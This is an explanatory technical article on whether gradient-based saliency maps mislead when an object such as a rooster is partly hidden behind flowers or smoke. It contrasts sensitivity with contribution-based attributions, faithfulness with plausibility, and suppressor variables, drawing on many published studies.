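# Reliability of gradient-based saliency maps when the target object is partly occluded

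## What does a gradient saliency map measure?

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly a small change to each pixel of an image would change the output of an image classifier, usually a neural network. Engineers and researchers use these maps to find which parts of a photograph a prediction depends on. The maps can mislead when something blocks part of the object. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster behind yellow flowers, which a network correctly classifies as "rooster". They argue that a gradient map of that prediction would mark the flowers, because the right changes to those pixels would reveal hidden parts of the bird. This is an argument about what a gradient map would show; the heat map they print marks the rooster's red comb and wattle.

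A gradient can be large on an *occluder*, an object that hides part of the target, even when the occluder gives the network no evidence for the class. If yellow flowers hide part of a rooster, they can therefore appear bright on the map even if the network hasn't learned to associate yellow flowers with roosters. Someone who sees the bright flowers will probably conclude that it has, perhaps because many of its training photographs came from the same farmyard. Such an association would be a real defect, and people use saliency maps to look for defects of this kind.

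### From a class score to a picture

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and produces one number for each class, which means 1,000 numbers for the ImageNet photo-recognition challenge. The number for class $c$ is the *class score*, or logit, written $S_c(I)$ for an image $I$. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Most work on saliency maps uses the class scores instead of these probabilities, because the probability of "rooster" also rises when the scores of other classes fall. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason for using class scores to generate images typical of a class, and they also computed their saliency maps from class scores.

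Their explanation of the method starts with a classifier much simpler than a neural network, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here the size of each weight in $w_c$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

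This $w$ is the gradient, which has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. If the entry for the red value of some pixel is 0.5, then raising that red value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.005. The size of the entry is the pixel's *sensitivity*. The approximation holds only near $I_0$, so it may be inaccurate for large changes, such as replacing a whole petal with feathers.

Turning the gradient into a picture takes a few more steps:

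1. Run the image through the network and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Work backwards from that class score to the pixels. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, delivers every entry of $w$ in one pass.
3. Drop the signs by taking absolute values. Some authors square the entries instead.
4. Combine the three colour values of each pixel into one number. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three.
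5. Scale the numbers to a range of brightness or colour and display them.

The last three steps affect what a viewer sees. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. It suggests a possible reason, which is that the sign of the gradient depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background produces a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background produces a positive one. But taking absolute values discards the sign, so bright flower pixels in a rooster's map don't show whether lighter or darker petals would raise the score. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map may come out almost entirely black unless the values are capped. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile. If the software scales each map to its own range, equal brightness in two maps need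 not mean equal sensitivity.

Simonyan and colleagues read the map as a ranking of pixels by how little one would have to change them to move the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object. They therefore took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's, and had a colour segmentation program draw the object's outline. This gave an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winner, which unlike their method had learned from labelled object locations, reached 29.9%. So for the networks of 2013 the expectation held often enough to be useful. It is less reliable when something covers part of the object. If the flowers were among the brightest 5%, the procedure would treat the yellow of the petals as one of the rooster's colours.

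A few years earlier, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had proposed explaining single predictions by gradients in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Their method was meant for classifiers in general, and it differentiated the class probability instead of the score. One of their experiments shows part of the rooster problem. They trained a support vector machine, an earlier kind of classifier, to tell handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. Because that classifier outputs no probabilities, they fitted a smooth classifier to imitate it and took the gradient of that one. For some of the twos, the gradient marked blank places where an eight would have further strokes. They described the result as a guide to editing the digit until its label changes.

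They also interpret those marks as showing that the digit counts as a two because the extra strokes are missing. That interpretation doesn't fit the flowers, because feathers in place of the petals would most likely have made the picture look more like a rooster, whereas extra strokes would have made the digit look less like a two.

### Related methods

Several other methods also produce an image-shaped array of scores, and people call all of the results saliency maps, attribution maps or heat maps. These are the ones that matter most for partly hidden objects:

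- Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's own value, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe as an approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero.
- Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates gradients along a straight path from a *baseline*, a reference image that is often all black, to the actual image.
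- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, discards negative values on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM, from the paper *Grad-CAM* (2016), takes gradients at the last convolutional layer, deep inside the network, and produces a coarse map.
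- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the output value backwards layer by layer and divides it among the pixels.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are meant to measure each pixel's *contribution*, its share of the output's value. With integrated gradients, the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. In the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, they add up to the output itself. This property is called *conservation*.

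The choice of attribution method affects the explanation in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heat map should state them. A bright patch on the flowers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

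### Partial occlusion and masking

The literature uses the word "occlusion" for two different things. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct class at each position. Plotted by position, these probabilities form a heat map, and low values show where covering the image most reduces the probability of the correct class. One photograph showed a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

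Zeiler and Fergus called this test occlusion sensitivity and the grey square an occluder. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) lists the procedure as the "Occlusion method", and *CottonLeafVision* (2026), a paper on recognising diseases of cotton plants, still uses Zeiler and Fergus's term. A clearer name is *masking*, in which an experimenter replaces pixels with a fill such as grey, blur or noise, and the result is a masking map. *Partial occlusion* can then refer to cases like the rooster's, where something in the photograph itself hides part of the object. A search for work on saliency maps and occlusion will probably return mostly papers about masking.

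With masking, the experimenter can compare the network's outputs for the original and altered images. No such comparison is possible for the rooster, because nobody has the photograph without the flowers, and a grey square over them would not reveal the bird. If the network gets no evidence from the petals, covering them should change the rooster score very little, while covering the comb should lower it. A masking map could therefore leave the flowers unmarked where a gradient map highlights them, and both could be correct, because the masking map records the effect of a large replacement with grey and the gradient map records the effect of a tiny shift in whichever direction affects the score.

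### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether a map that marks the flowers has failed depends on what the map is supposed to match. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that they found many authors had conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. A saliency map is plausible to the extent that it matches what a person would point to, and faithful to the extent that it describes what the network's output depends on.

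A map can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Suppose that small changes to the petals shift the rooster score more than small changes anywhere else. A map that marks the flowers is then a faithful description of the classifier's sensitivity, though almost everyone who looks at it will find it implausible. Now suppose that an illustrator traces the visible parts of the rooster and colours them red. The tracing is as plausible as a map can be, but it was made without the classifier. If the classifier relied on the straw on the ground, the tracing would not show this.

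Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because a person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also exclude human-made labels, because these record what the model *should* have done. By that rule, the overlap between a saliency map and the rooster's outline measures only plausibility. Their paper is about language processing, but their argument does not depend on the input being text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) maintains the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility for current language models.

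They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation misdescribes it. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, including for particular regions of the input space. Photographs of partly hidden objects are a natural candidate, because a method might describe the network well enough when the whole bird is in view and badly when half of it is behind flowers.

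In practice people still judge the maps by eye. *CottonLeafVision* presents Grad-CAM maps that fall on the diseased parts of a leaf and infers that "the model is processing the images properly". This treats a plausible map as a faithful one. The paper's masking test, in which the network's performance dropped when the diseased spots were covered, is better evidence because it measures the network's behavior rather than a viewer's impression. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* is more cautious. It shows a dog with a book, which the VGG-16 network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book area. Molnar finds the first result odd and the second senseless, but concedes that we can't tell what the network used without a known correct explanation.

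*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) is an example of how the maps are taught today. The book is a set of lecture notes that, according to its preface, an AI model distilled from online course notes. It correctly defines a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction, but in the same sentence it describes this as a pixel the network is "looking at". That description can lead readers to blame the flowers.

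An experiment in the same chapter is evidence against the gloss. Birchfield added a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every car picture in a training set, then trained a small network to tell cats from cars. The network came to depend on the square, with an accuracy of 98.0% on test images that had it and 63.0% on test images that did not. On images with the square, the brightest point of the gradient map fell inside that corner 96% of the time. On images without it, the brightest point still fell there 56% of the time, although the corner held only ordinary background. The most likely explanation is that white pixels in that spot would have changed the score a great deal, which is all that a gradient measures. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had made the same point about a network that detects cars, describing the gradient as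 an answer to the question "what makes this image more/less a car?"

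## How do explanations of a change in the output differ from explanations of its value?

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* contrasts using a gradient to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" with answering the more basic question, "what makes this image a car?" Answering the first question explains a change in the output, while answering the second explains the output's value by identifying which pixels produced the network's score. Most people who look at a heat map want to know where the score came from.

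Samek and colleagues use the rooster behind the flowers to pull these two apart. With the petals turned into feathers, more of the bird would be visible and the score would most probably rise, so a gradient map should mark the petals, although they are not what led to the prediction. (The step from so large a change to the gradient needs a defence of its own.)

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares two heat maps for a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map has large values on the empty street. Samek and colleagues explain that the street is no evidence for a scooter, but that adding motorbike-like structures there would certainly increase the score. The map from layer-wise relevance propagation marks only scooter-like structures. The rooster paper includes a similar pair of maps for a volcano,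 and its sensitivity map has large values in the sky.

The empty street and the sky aren't hiding a scooter or a volcano. If the explanation is right, the gradient can be large wherever evidence for the class could appear, whether or not an object is in the way, and the rooster is one example. Partial occlusion would be a special case in which the location of the missing evidence is obvious.

The same distinction goes by several names. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) separates "gradients" from "attribution methods", whose scores should add up to approximately the original output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues use the terms "local" and "global" attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A global method still explains a single image, but it compares that image with a baseline that may be far away, whereas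 a local method considers only the image's immediate neighbourhood.

### What the scores add up to

Write $f(x)$ for the class score of an image $x$, and $x_i$ for one of its input values. Squaring the entries of the gradient gives sensitivity scores that obey the equation on the left. A method with conservation gives contributions $R_i$ that obey the one on the right:

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \qquad\qquad \sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

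The squared length of the gradient, $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, measures how steeply the score changes around the image, not how high the score is. If an engineer added 100 to the rooster score of every image, $f(x)$ would rise by 100 and the gradient map would stay the same. The contributions that explain the score's value would have to change, because they must add up to the new total. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that the gradient of a small network with one hidden layer stays the same however much the constant that the network adds at its output changes.

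The sensitivity equation holds for any function that has a gradient, since it only restates the definition of a vector's length. Conservation does constrain the map, but only weakly, because a map that gave the whole score to a single pixel in the corner would satisfy it. Samek and colleagues accept this in the scooter paper, writing that a good decomposition must also meet other criteria.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two kinds of score also have different units. A sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, and a contribution is an amount of output. Its example is the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ with both inputs at zero. The gradient is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. But the output's value of 1 comes entirely from $\cos(X_2)$.

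### Four patches of a rooster

A small made-up classifier shows how the two kinds of explanation can disagree when part of the object is hidden. It follows the linear model in the scooter paper, where the score is a sum of products $x_p w_p$. Here $x_p$ is how much of a rooster feature is visible in patch $p$, and the weight $w_p$ sets how strongly that feature affects the score. In this picture, flowers completely cover the rooster's body, so $x_p$ is 0 there.

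| Patch | Feature presence $x_p$ | Weight $w_p$ | Squared sensitivity $w_p^2$ | Contribution $x_p w_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comb | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Wattle | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Body, covered by flowers | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 14 | 2.5 |

The contributions sum to the score, $f = 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 2.5$. The covered patch has the highest sensitivity, with 64% of the total squared sensitivity (9 out of 14), but contributes nothing to the score. The comb has 29% of the squared sensitivity and contributes 80% of the score.

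Changing the picture would show that both columns are correct. Uncovering a tenth of the body would raise the score by 0.3, while uncovering a tenth more of the wattle would raise it by 0.1. Uncovering the whole body would bring the score to 5.5. Erasing the comb would cut the score from 2.5 to 0.5, and replacing the flowers with sky would leave it at 2.5.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for a feature to receive a strong contribution: it must differ from its reference value, which is zero here, and the output must be sensitive to it. The covered body meets only the second condition and the sky meets neither, but their contributions are the same. The sensitivities distinguish a hidden part that matters a great deal from a patch of sky that doesn't matter at all, which the contributions alone cannot do.

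The sensitivity column doesn't depend on the picture. If the flowers are removed, the body's contribution goes from 0 to 3, but its squared sensitivity is still 9. A photograph of an empty farmyard would also give 4, 1, 9 and 0. For a linear classifier, the sensitivity map therefore describes the class "rooster", not this image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, warn against a similar confusion with an example of partial occlusion. Wheels and a handlebar may distinguish bicycles on average, but if something hides them in one photograph, they can't explain why a classifier recognised that bicycle. It must have used other parts or the context, such as a cyclist. A deep network's gradient does vary from image to image, but its map isn't guaranteed to leave out features the image lacks.

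The example's input counts rooster features, so the covered patch has a presence of 0, which makes contributions look more reliable than they may be on a real network. A real network receives colours, and a yellow petal has high red and green values. Multiplying the gradient by those values could easily give the petals a contribution. The table proves that the two measures can disagree completely, but not that value-based methods leave real occluders unmarked.

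### How strong is the argument?

The rooster example is an illustration without a computed gradient map, and Samek and colleagues don't report testing how the score would change if the bird were uncovered. The scooter example is better evidence because its map was computed, but the explanation of the map is still a conjecture, since they don't report drawing motorbike parts on the street and recording the new score.

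Noise could also explain the bright street. The gradients of deep networks vary erratically, an effect called gradient shattering. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues illustrates it with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient for "barbell" changed much more quickly from frame to frame than the prediction did. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats shattering as a further fault of sensitivity analysis, separate from its explaining a change in the prediction. In the 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues described the sensitivity maps for two collections of scene photographs as close to random. Such noise could make the street bright even where no plausible change would help the prediction. If missing evidence were the cause, the bright pixels should cluster where parts of the object would fit, but establishing this takes many images.

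Samek and Müller, who made this argument, also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that comes out ahead in each of these papers. They admit in the 2020 review to "a slightly biased point of view". Their main numerical evidence comes from replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the class score fell, a test that suits a method designed to find the sources of the score. They concede in the 2015 paper that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem".

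The distinction doesn't depend on their interests, because other groups have reached it independently. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested it on a problem where they could compute the right answers. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos defined by three equations. Its state, given by three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, circles in one of two lobes and occasionally switches to the other. They used only the equations to derive one reference for sensitivity and two for contributions, and each type of method agreed best with the reference built to match it. The correlation between the gradient and the methods that weight it by the input, such as gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, was close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02), but reached 0.35 when they ignored the signs.

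In that experiment, the region between the lobes, where $x$ and $y$ are near zero, closely resembles the covered patch. A small push there can send the system into the other lobe, and the gradient is largest there. Gradient times input gives $x$ and $y$ little credit, however, because their values are nearly zero. The reversal therefore occurs in a trained network as well as in the table of invented numbers. But a forecaster with three inputs is very different from an image classifier, and the result doesn't show how common the pattern is in photographs.

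*DECAF* (You, 2026) offers related evidence from image classifiers about what the size of a reaction can reveal. It took pairs of pictures with the same object and different backgrounds, revealed both pictures of a pair step by step, and tracked the difference between their scores. This difference counts as evidence if it points the same way as the difference between the complete pictures, as contradiction if it points the opposite way, and as fragility if the complete pictures score about the same. In an audit of 72 models, among cases with nearly identical total reactions, the largest of these three components matched the model's independently measured behaviour 96.4% of the time. The size of the reaction alone did so 35.0% of the time, about what guessing among three options would give. These were reactions to large changes, not gradients. But a saliency map made from absolute gradients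 also records only the size of a reaction, so there is little reason to expect it to show what the reaction means.

### When the change is what matters

The gradient still correctly measures the effect of small changes, which is sometimes what people want to know. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that grow over ten years into a capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, evidently a slip.) The first investment contributed far more, but the next dollar should go into the second, and only the gradient shows this.

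They name adversarial perturbations as a practical use, because the gradient helps to find these tiny alterations to an image that disrupt the network's output. Samek and colleagues suggest in their 2020 review that when a model predicts poor health for a patient or low strength for a material, an explanation could hint at therapies or design changes that would improve the score. That is a question about change, and contributions can mislead here, just as they would for the investor.

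In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the gradient always shows whether the output reacts to changes in a feature, if the changes are small enough. They also proved that integrated gradients and other methods with two common properties can do no better than random guessing on this question, unless the user knows more about the network. One property is conservation. The other is that when each feature acts on the output separately, the method gives each feature the score it would get alone.

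This is because such contributions depend on how the network behaves all the way out to the baseline. Two networks can therefore react in opposite ways to small changes to an image and still give a feature the same contribution. The output can even be sensitive to a feature whose contribution is zero, as it is with the covered patch. The guessing result is about the worst case over a rich class of networks, so it doesn't mean integrated gradients fails on every network that people train.

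Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise-linear functions, no saliency map can in general both account for the output's value and depend only on the weights that apply around the input, which determine how the output responds to small changes. In their two-input example, the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither input exceeds 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both do. The gradient is the same at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, gives 2.5 and 3.5 at the nearer point and 10 and 6 at the farther one, so the more important input switches from $x_2$ to $x_1$. They call this counter-intuitive, but it correctly accounts for how the output builds up from zero, since most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies where $x_2$ has the larger weight.

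The guarantee for the gradient holds only when the changes are small enough, which matters for photographs. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, with ten networks for each. They varied individual pixels by up to a tenth of their range and tested how well each method predicted whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that pixel. On all three sets of images, every method, including the plain gradient, did little better than random guessing. The gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, which they attributed to simpler models. The image networks were modest ones from 2022, with about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Still, the gradient was not a useful guide in these tests even when a single pixel changed by at most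 a tenth of its range, and turning petals into feathers would mean changing many pixels at once, most of them by more than that.

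## When does the gradient become large where the object is hidden?

A gradient map may not mark the flowers, even if replacing them with feathers would raise the rooster score. The gradient measures the effect of tiny pixel changes, and the score could stay flat under those even if uncovering the whole bird would raise it steeply. Whether it stays flat depends on the state of the units inside the network.

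### Saturated and inactive units

Suppose a network scores roosters by the visible share of the comb, $c$, and the visible share of the body, $b$:

$$f = \min(1, 2c) + \max(0, 3b - 1)$$

The comb term is *saturated*, meaning it stops growing, once half of the comb is visible. The body term stays at zero until a third of the body is visible, then rises steeply. Rectified linear units, which are common in image networks and output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, can easily produce both shapes. The body term is one such unit, and the comb term, $1 - \max(0, 1 - 2c)$, uses another.

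| Comb visible $c$ | Body visible $b$ | Output $f$ | Gradient for comb | Gradient for body | Gain from uncovering the rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the whole comb and half of the body in view, the restoration argument works perfectly. The gradient for the body is 3 and half of the body is missing, so uncovering it adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The comb supplies 1 of the 1.5 points in the current output, but its gradient is zero because losing a little of it would change nothing, although losing all of it would cut the output to 0.5.

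The argument fails when flowers cover the whole body. Uncovering the body would now add 2, more than before, but the gradient is zero because an inactive rectified unit blocks it completely. (Units with a smoother activation curve let a little through.) A gradient map can therefore fail to highlight the occluder that hides the most. The petals are highlighted only if something has already partly activated a detector for what lies behind them.

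The gradient can become large where the bird is hidden if the visible part of the bird activates a detector that also covers the hidden part. Suppose a body detector computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a window and becomes active above a threshold. Once it is active, the gradient at each pixel in the window is proportional to that pixel's weight, whatever the pixel shows. If feathers in the uncovered half activate the detector, the petals over the other half receive as much gradient as feathers would have received there. Petals are therefore more likely to appear bright in the saliency map when they hide half of a wing than when they hide all of it.

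In a deep network, layers of small edge and texture detectors lie between the pixels and the body detector. The gradient can reach the petals only through small detectors that are active there. Petals have edges, so some of these detectors will be active, but those for feather texture may well not be. If this is right, a patterned occluder should tend to get more gradient than a plain one, mainly because its pattern activates more of the small detectors, whatever object is hidden.

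Some features also raise the score only in combination. For example, a score might contain the product $uv$, where $u$ is the presence of a wing's outline and $v$ is the presence of its texture. If flowers hide both, the gradient with respect to each is zero. Restoring both would add 1 to the score, but restoring only one would add nothing. The gradient doesn't reflect the joint gain because it measures the effect of changing each input separately.

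How much this matters for real photographs is harder to say. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, compared an image's first gradient with gradients that they recomputed as the image changed. Their procedure blurs the pixels with small gradients, nudges the others in the direction that favours a chosen class, computes a new gradient and repeats. One photograph showed two dogs, and the network Xception gave it a 99.98% probability of "English springer" and 0.01% of "Border collie". With the first gradient kept throughout, the most salient 5% of pixels lay on both dogs for both classes. With recomputed gradients, "English springer" picked out the dog in front and "Border collie" the dog at the back. (To the researchers both dogs looked like springers, so the network was probably wrong about the second one.)

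In some of Rosenzweig and colleagues' eight examples, the first gradient led almost straight to an image that the network assigned to the chosen class with high confidence. In others, the procedure reached such an image only after blurring half or three quarters of the picture. So the tangent is only sometimes a good guide to large changes. Eight images are too few to tell how often, and the researchers judged the maps partly by how sensible they looked. They also blurred the pixels that the recomputed maps marked, and the probability of the class fell in 14 of the 16 cases.

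### Smoke in front of the object

An occluder can also get a large gradient because the network needs its pixels in order to see past it. Suppose thin smoke drifts in front of the rooster. Let $y$ be the brightness pattern that reveals the comb, and $e$ the brightness that the smoke adds. One patch of the image shows the comb through the smoke, and a neighbouring patch shows only smoke:

$$x_1 = y + e, \qquad x_2 = e$$

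A classifier can recover the comb exactly by computing $x_1 - x_2 = y$. Its gradient equals its weights, 1 and −1. After the software takes absolute values, the smoke-only patch is as bright on the map as the comb. But $x_2$ contains no information about $y$, so a classifier that received only that patch could do no better than guess.

This is the first example in Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with smoke in place of a heartbeat that disturbs a brain recording. They warned neuroscientists against taking a classifier's large weights as a sign of where a mental process happens, and imagined a surgeon choosing where to cut on that basis. In their second example, two classes differ on average in channel 1 but not in channel 2. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel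 2, and 0.92 for the best linear combination of the two, which gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied the argument to saliency maps. They call the informative part of the input the signal and the part to be removed the distractor. The weights of a linear model must cancel the distractor, so their direction depends largely on the distractor. In their words, the gradient "tells us how to extract the signal, not what the signal is". If the second patch contained only half as much smoke, $x_2 = e/2$, the classifier would need a weight of −2 to remove it, and the fainter smoke would get the larger gradient.

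An exact formula for a slightly more general case comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The disturbances in the two patches need not be identical here. They have a correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the best classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

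The smoke-only patch gets no gradient if its smoke is unrelated to the smoke over the comb ($c = 0$). It gets a large gradient if the two vary together and the smoke over the comb varies more. In one of the paper's illustrations, with a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the uninformative input has 1.01 times the weight of the informative one. The paper also derives non-zero scores for the uninformative input under several other methods, including integrated gradients.

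Cancellation therefore needs a disturbance that is spread over several pixels in a regular way, such as smoke, glare, haze or reflections in a window. Noise that is independent in each pixel can't be cancelled this way, because the noise in one pixel can't be used to predict the noise in the next. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the weights do line up with the signal when there is no structured distractor.

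Opaque petals replace the light from the bird, so there is nothing to subtract, but they can still change how a classifier should interpret the missing body. Suppose half of all photographs show a rooster and, independently, half have flowers in front of the place where its body would be. A photograph with neither a body nor flowers in that place has no rooster, while one with flowers there still has a 50% chance of containing one. Adding flowers to the empty place therefore raises an ideal classifier's probability of "rooster" from 0 to 50%, even though flowers are just as common in photographs without a rooster. Photograph classifiers may not learn anything like this, but the example shows that an opaque occluder can affect a good classifier without being associated with the class.

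### Experiments with suppressor variables

Statisticians call such inputs *suppressor variables*. A suppressor has no statistical association with the answer, but it improves predictions when combined with other inputs. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built 8-by-8-pixel images in which they knew exactly which pixels were suppressors. The signal, which differed between two classes, occupied the upper and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped half of the signal, much as smoke might cover half of a bird. The upper right corner contained distractor without signal. They added correlated noise to every pixel, made 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers on them.

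At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfect, and the gradient still marked the upper right corner. Wilming and colleagues scored the maps by the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing would score 0.5. Three of the methods they tested, including the popular LIME, levelled off at around 0.6. The gradient scored higher and came third in the comparison of maps for single images, behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Kindermans and colleagues had designed those two methods to ignore distractors by learning from the training data what the signal looks like. In this experiment, then, the gradient falsely marked the distractor but still ranked many of the signal pixels correctly.

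In a second version of the experiment, closer to the case of an object entirely behind smoke, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered all of it. The classifiers had to rely more on the corner that contained only the distractor to clean up the signal, and their accuracy fell slightly. For the methods that suppressors mislead, the share of real signal pixels among the top-ranked ones dropped significantly. The more completely the disturbance covers the object, the more a classifier must use pixels beside the object to remove the disturbance.

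These images were tiny and had a distractor in a fixed place, and the researchers don't claim that their numbers hold elsewhere. They write that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice. Kindermans and colleagues provide some evidence from VGG-16, a full-sized network, and ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they estimated the signal in its input, subtracted it, and measured how well the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. After subtracting a good estimate, the remainder should not predict the output at all. When they assumed that the signal lies in the direction of the neuron's weights, the estimate removed some of the predictive information in the first layer but did little better than a random direction in the higher layers. Directions learned from data removed far more. They concluded that the network's weights serve largely to cancel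 distractors. But a distractor here is anything in a photograph that a neuron has to filter out, and the test didn't separate occluders from other distractors.

Whether a bright patch of smoke counts as an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the answer, which makes every mark on a suppressor a false positive. But the mark is still faithful to the classifier, because a gradient measures the effect of changing each pixel alone, and brightening only the smoke-only patch does change the output. Wilming and colleagues reply that when smoke thickens in that patch, it also thickens in front of the comb, so both inputs rise together and their effects cancel (1 − 1 = 0).

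Somebody looking for defects needs to distinguish a suppressor from a *confounder*, such as a watermark that happens to appear on many pictures of one class. The saliency map can look the same for a classifier that subtracts smoke, which is working well, and one that relies on a watermark, which will fail when the watermark is gone. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes this point about attributes such as sex or ethnicity that a model is not supposed to use. A high score for such an attribute may only mean that the model removes variation related to it from other inputs.

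Later experiments extend the problem to classifiers that are not linear. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, found that popular methods often failed to beat random maps or simple edge detectors on images with known signal pixels. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example in which the class depends on whether two hidden signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign. The third input, $x_3$, contains only a disturbance that also affects the other two. The ideal decision function and its gradient for $x_3$ are

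$$f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_3} = s_1 - s_2$$

The suppressor's gradient is thus zero only when the two signals happen to be equal. In a linear classifier, a suppressor has the same gradient in every image, but here the gradient changes from image to image, so a viewer can't learn to discount it.

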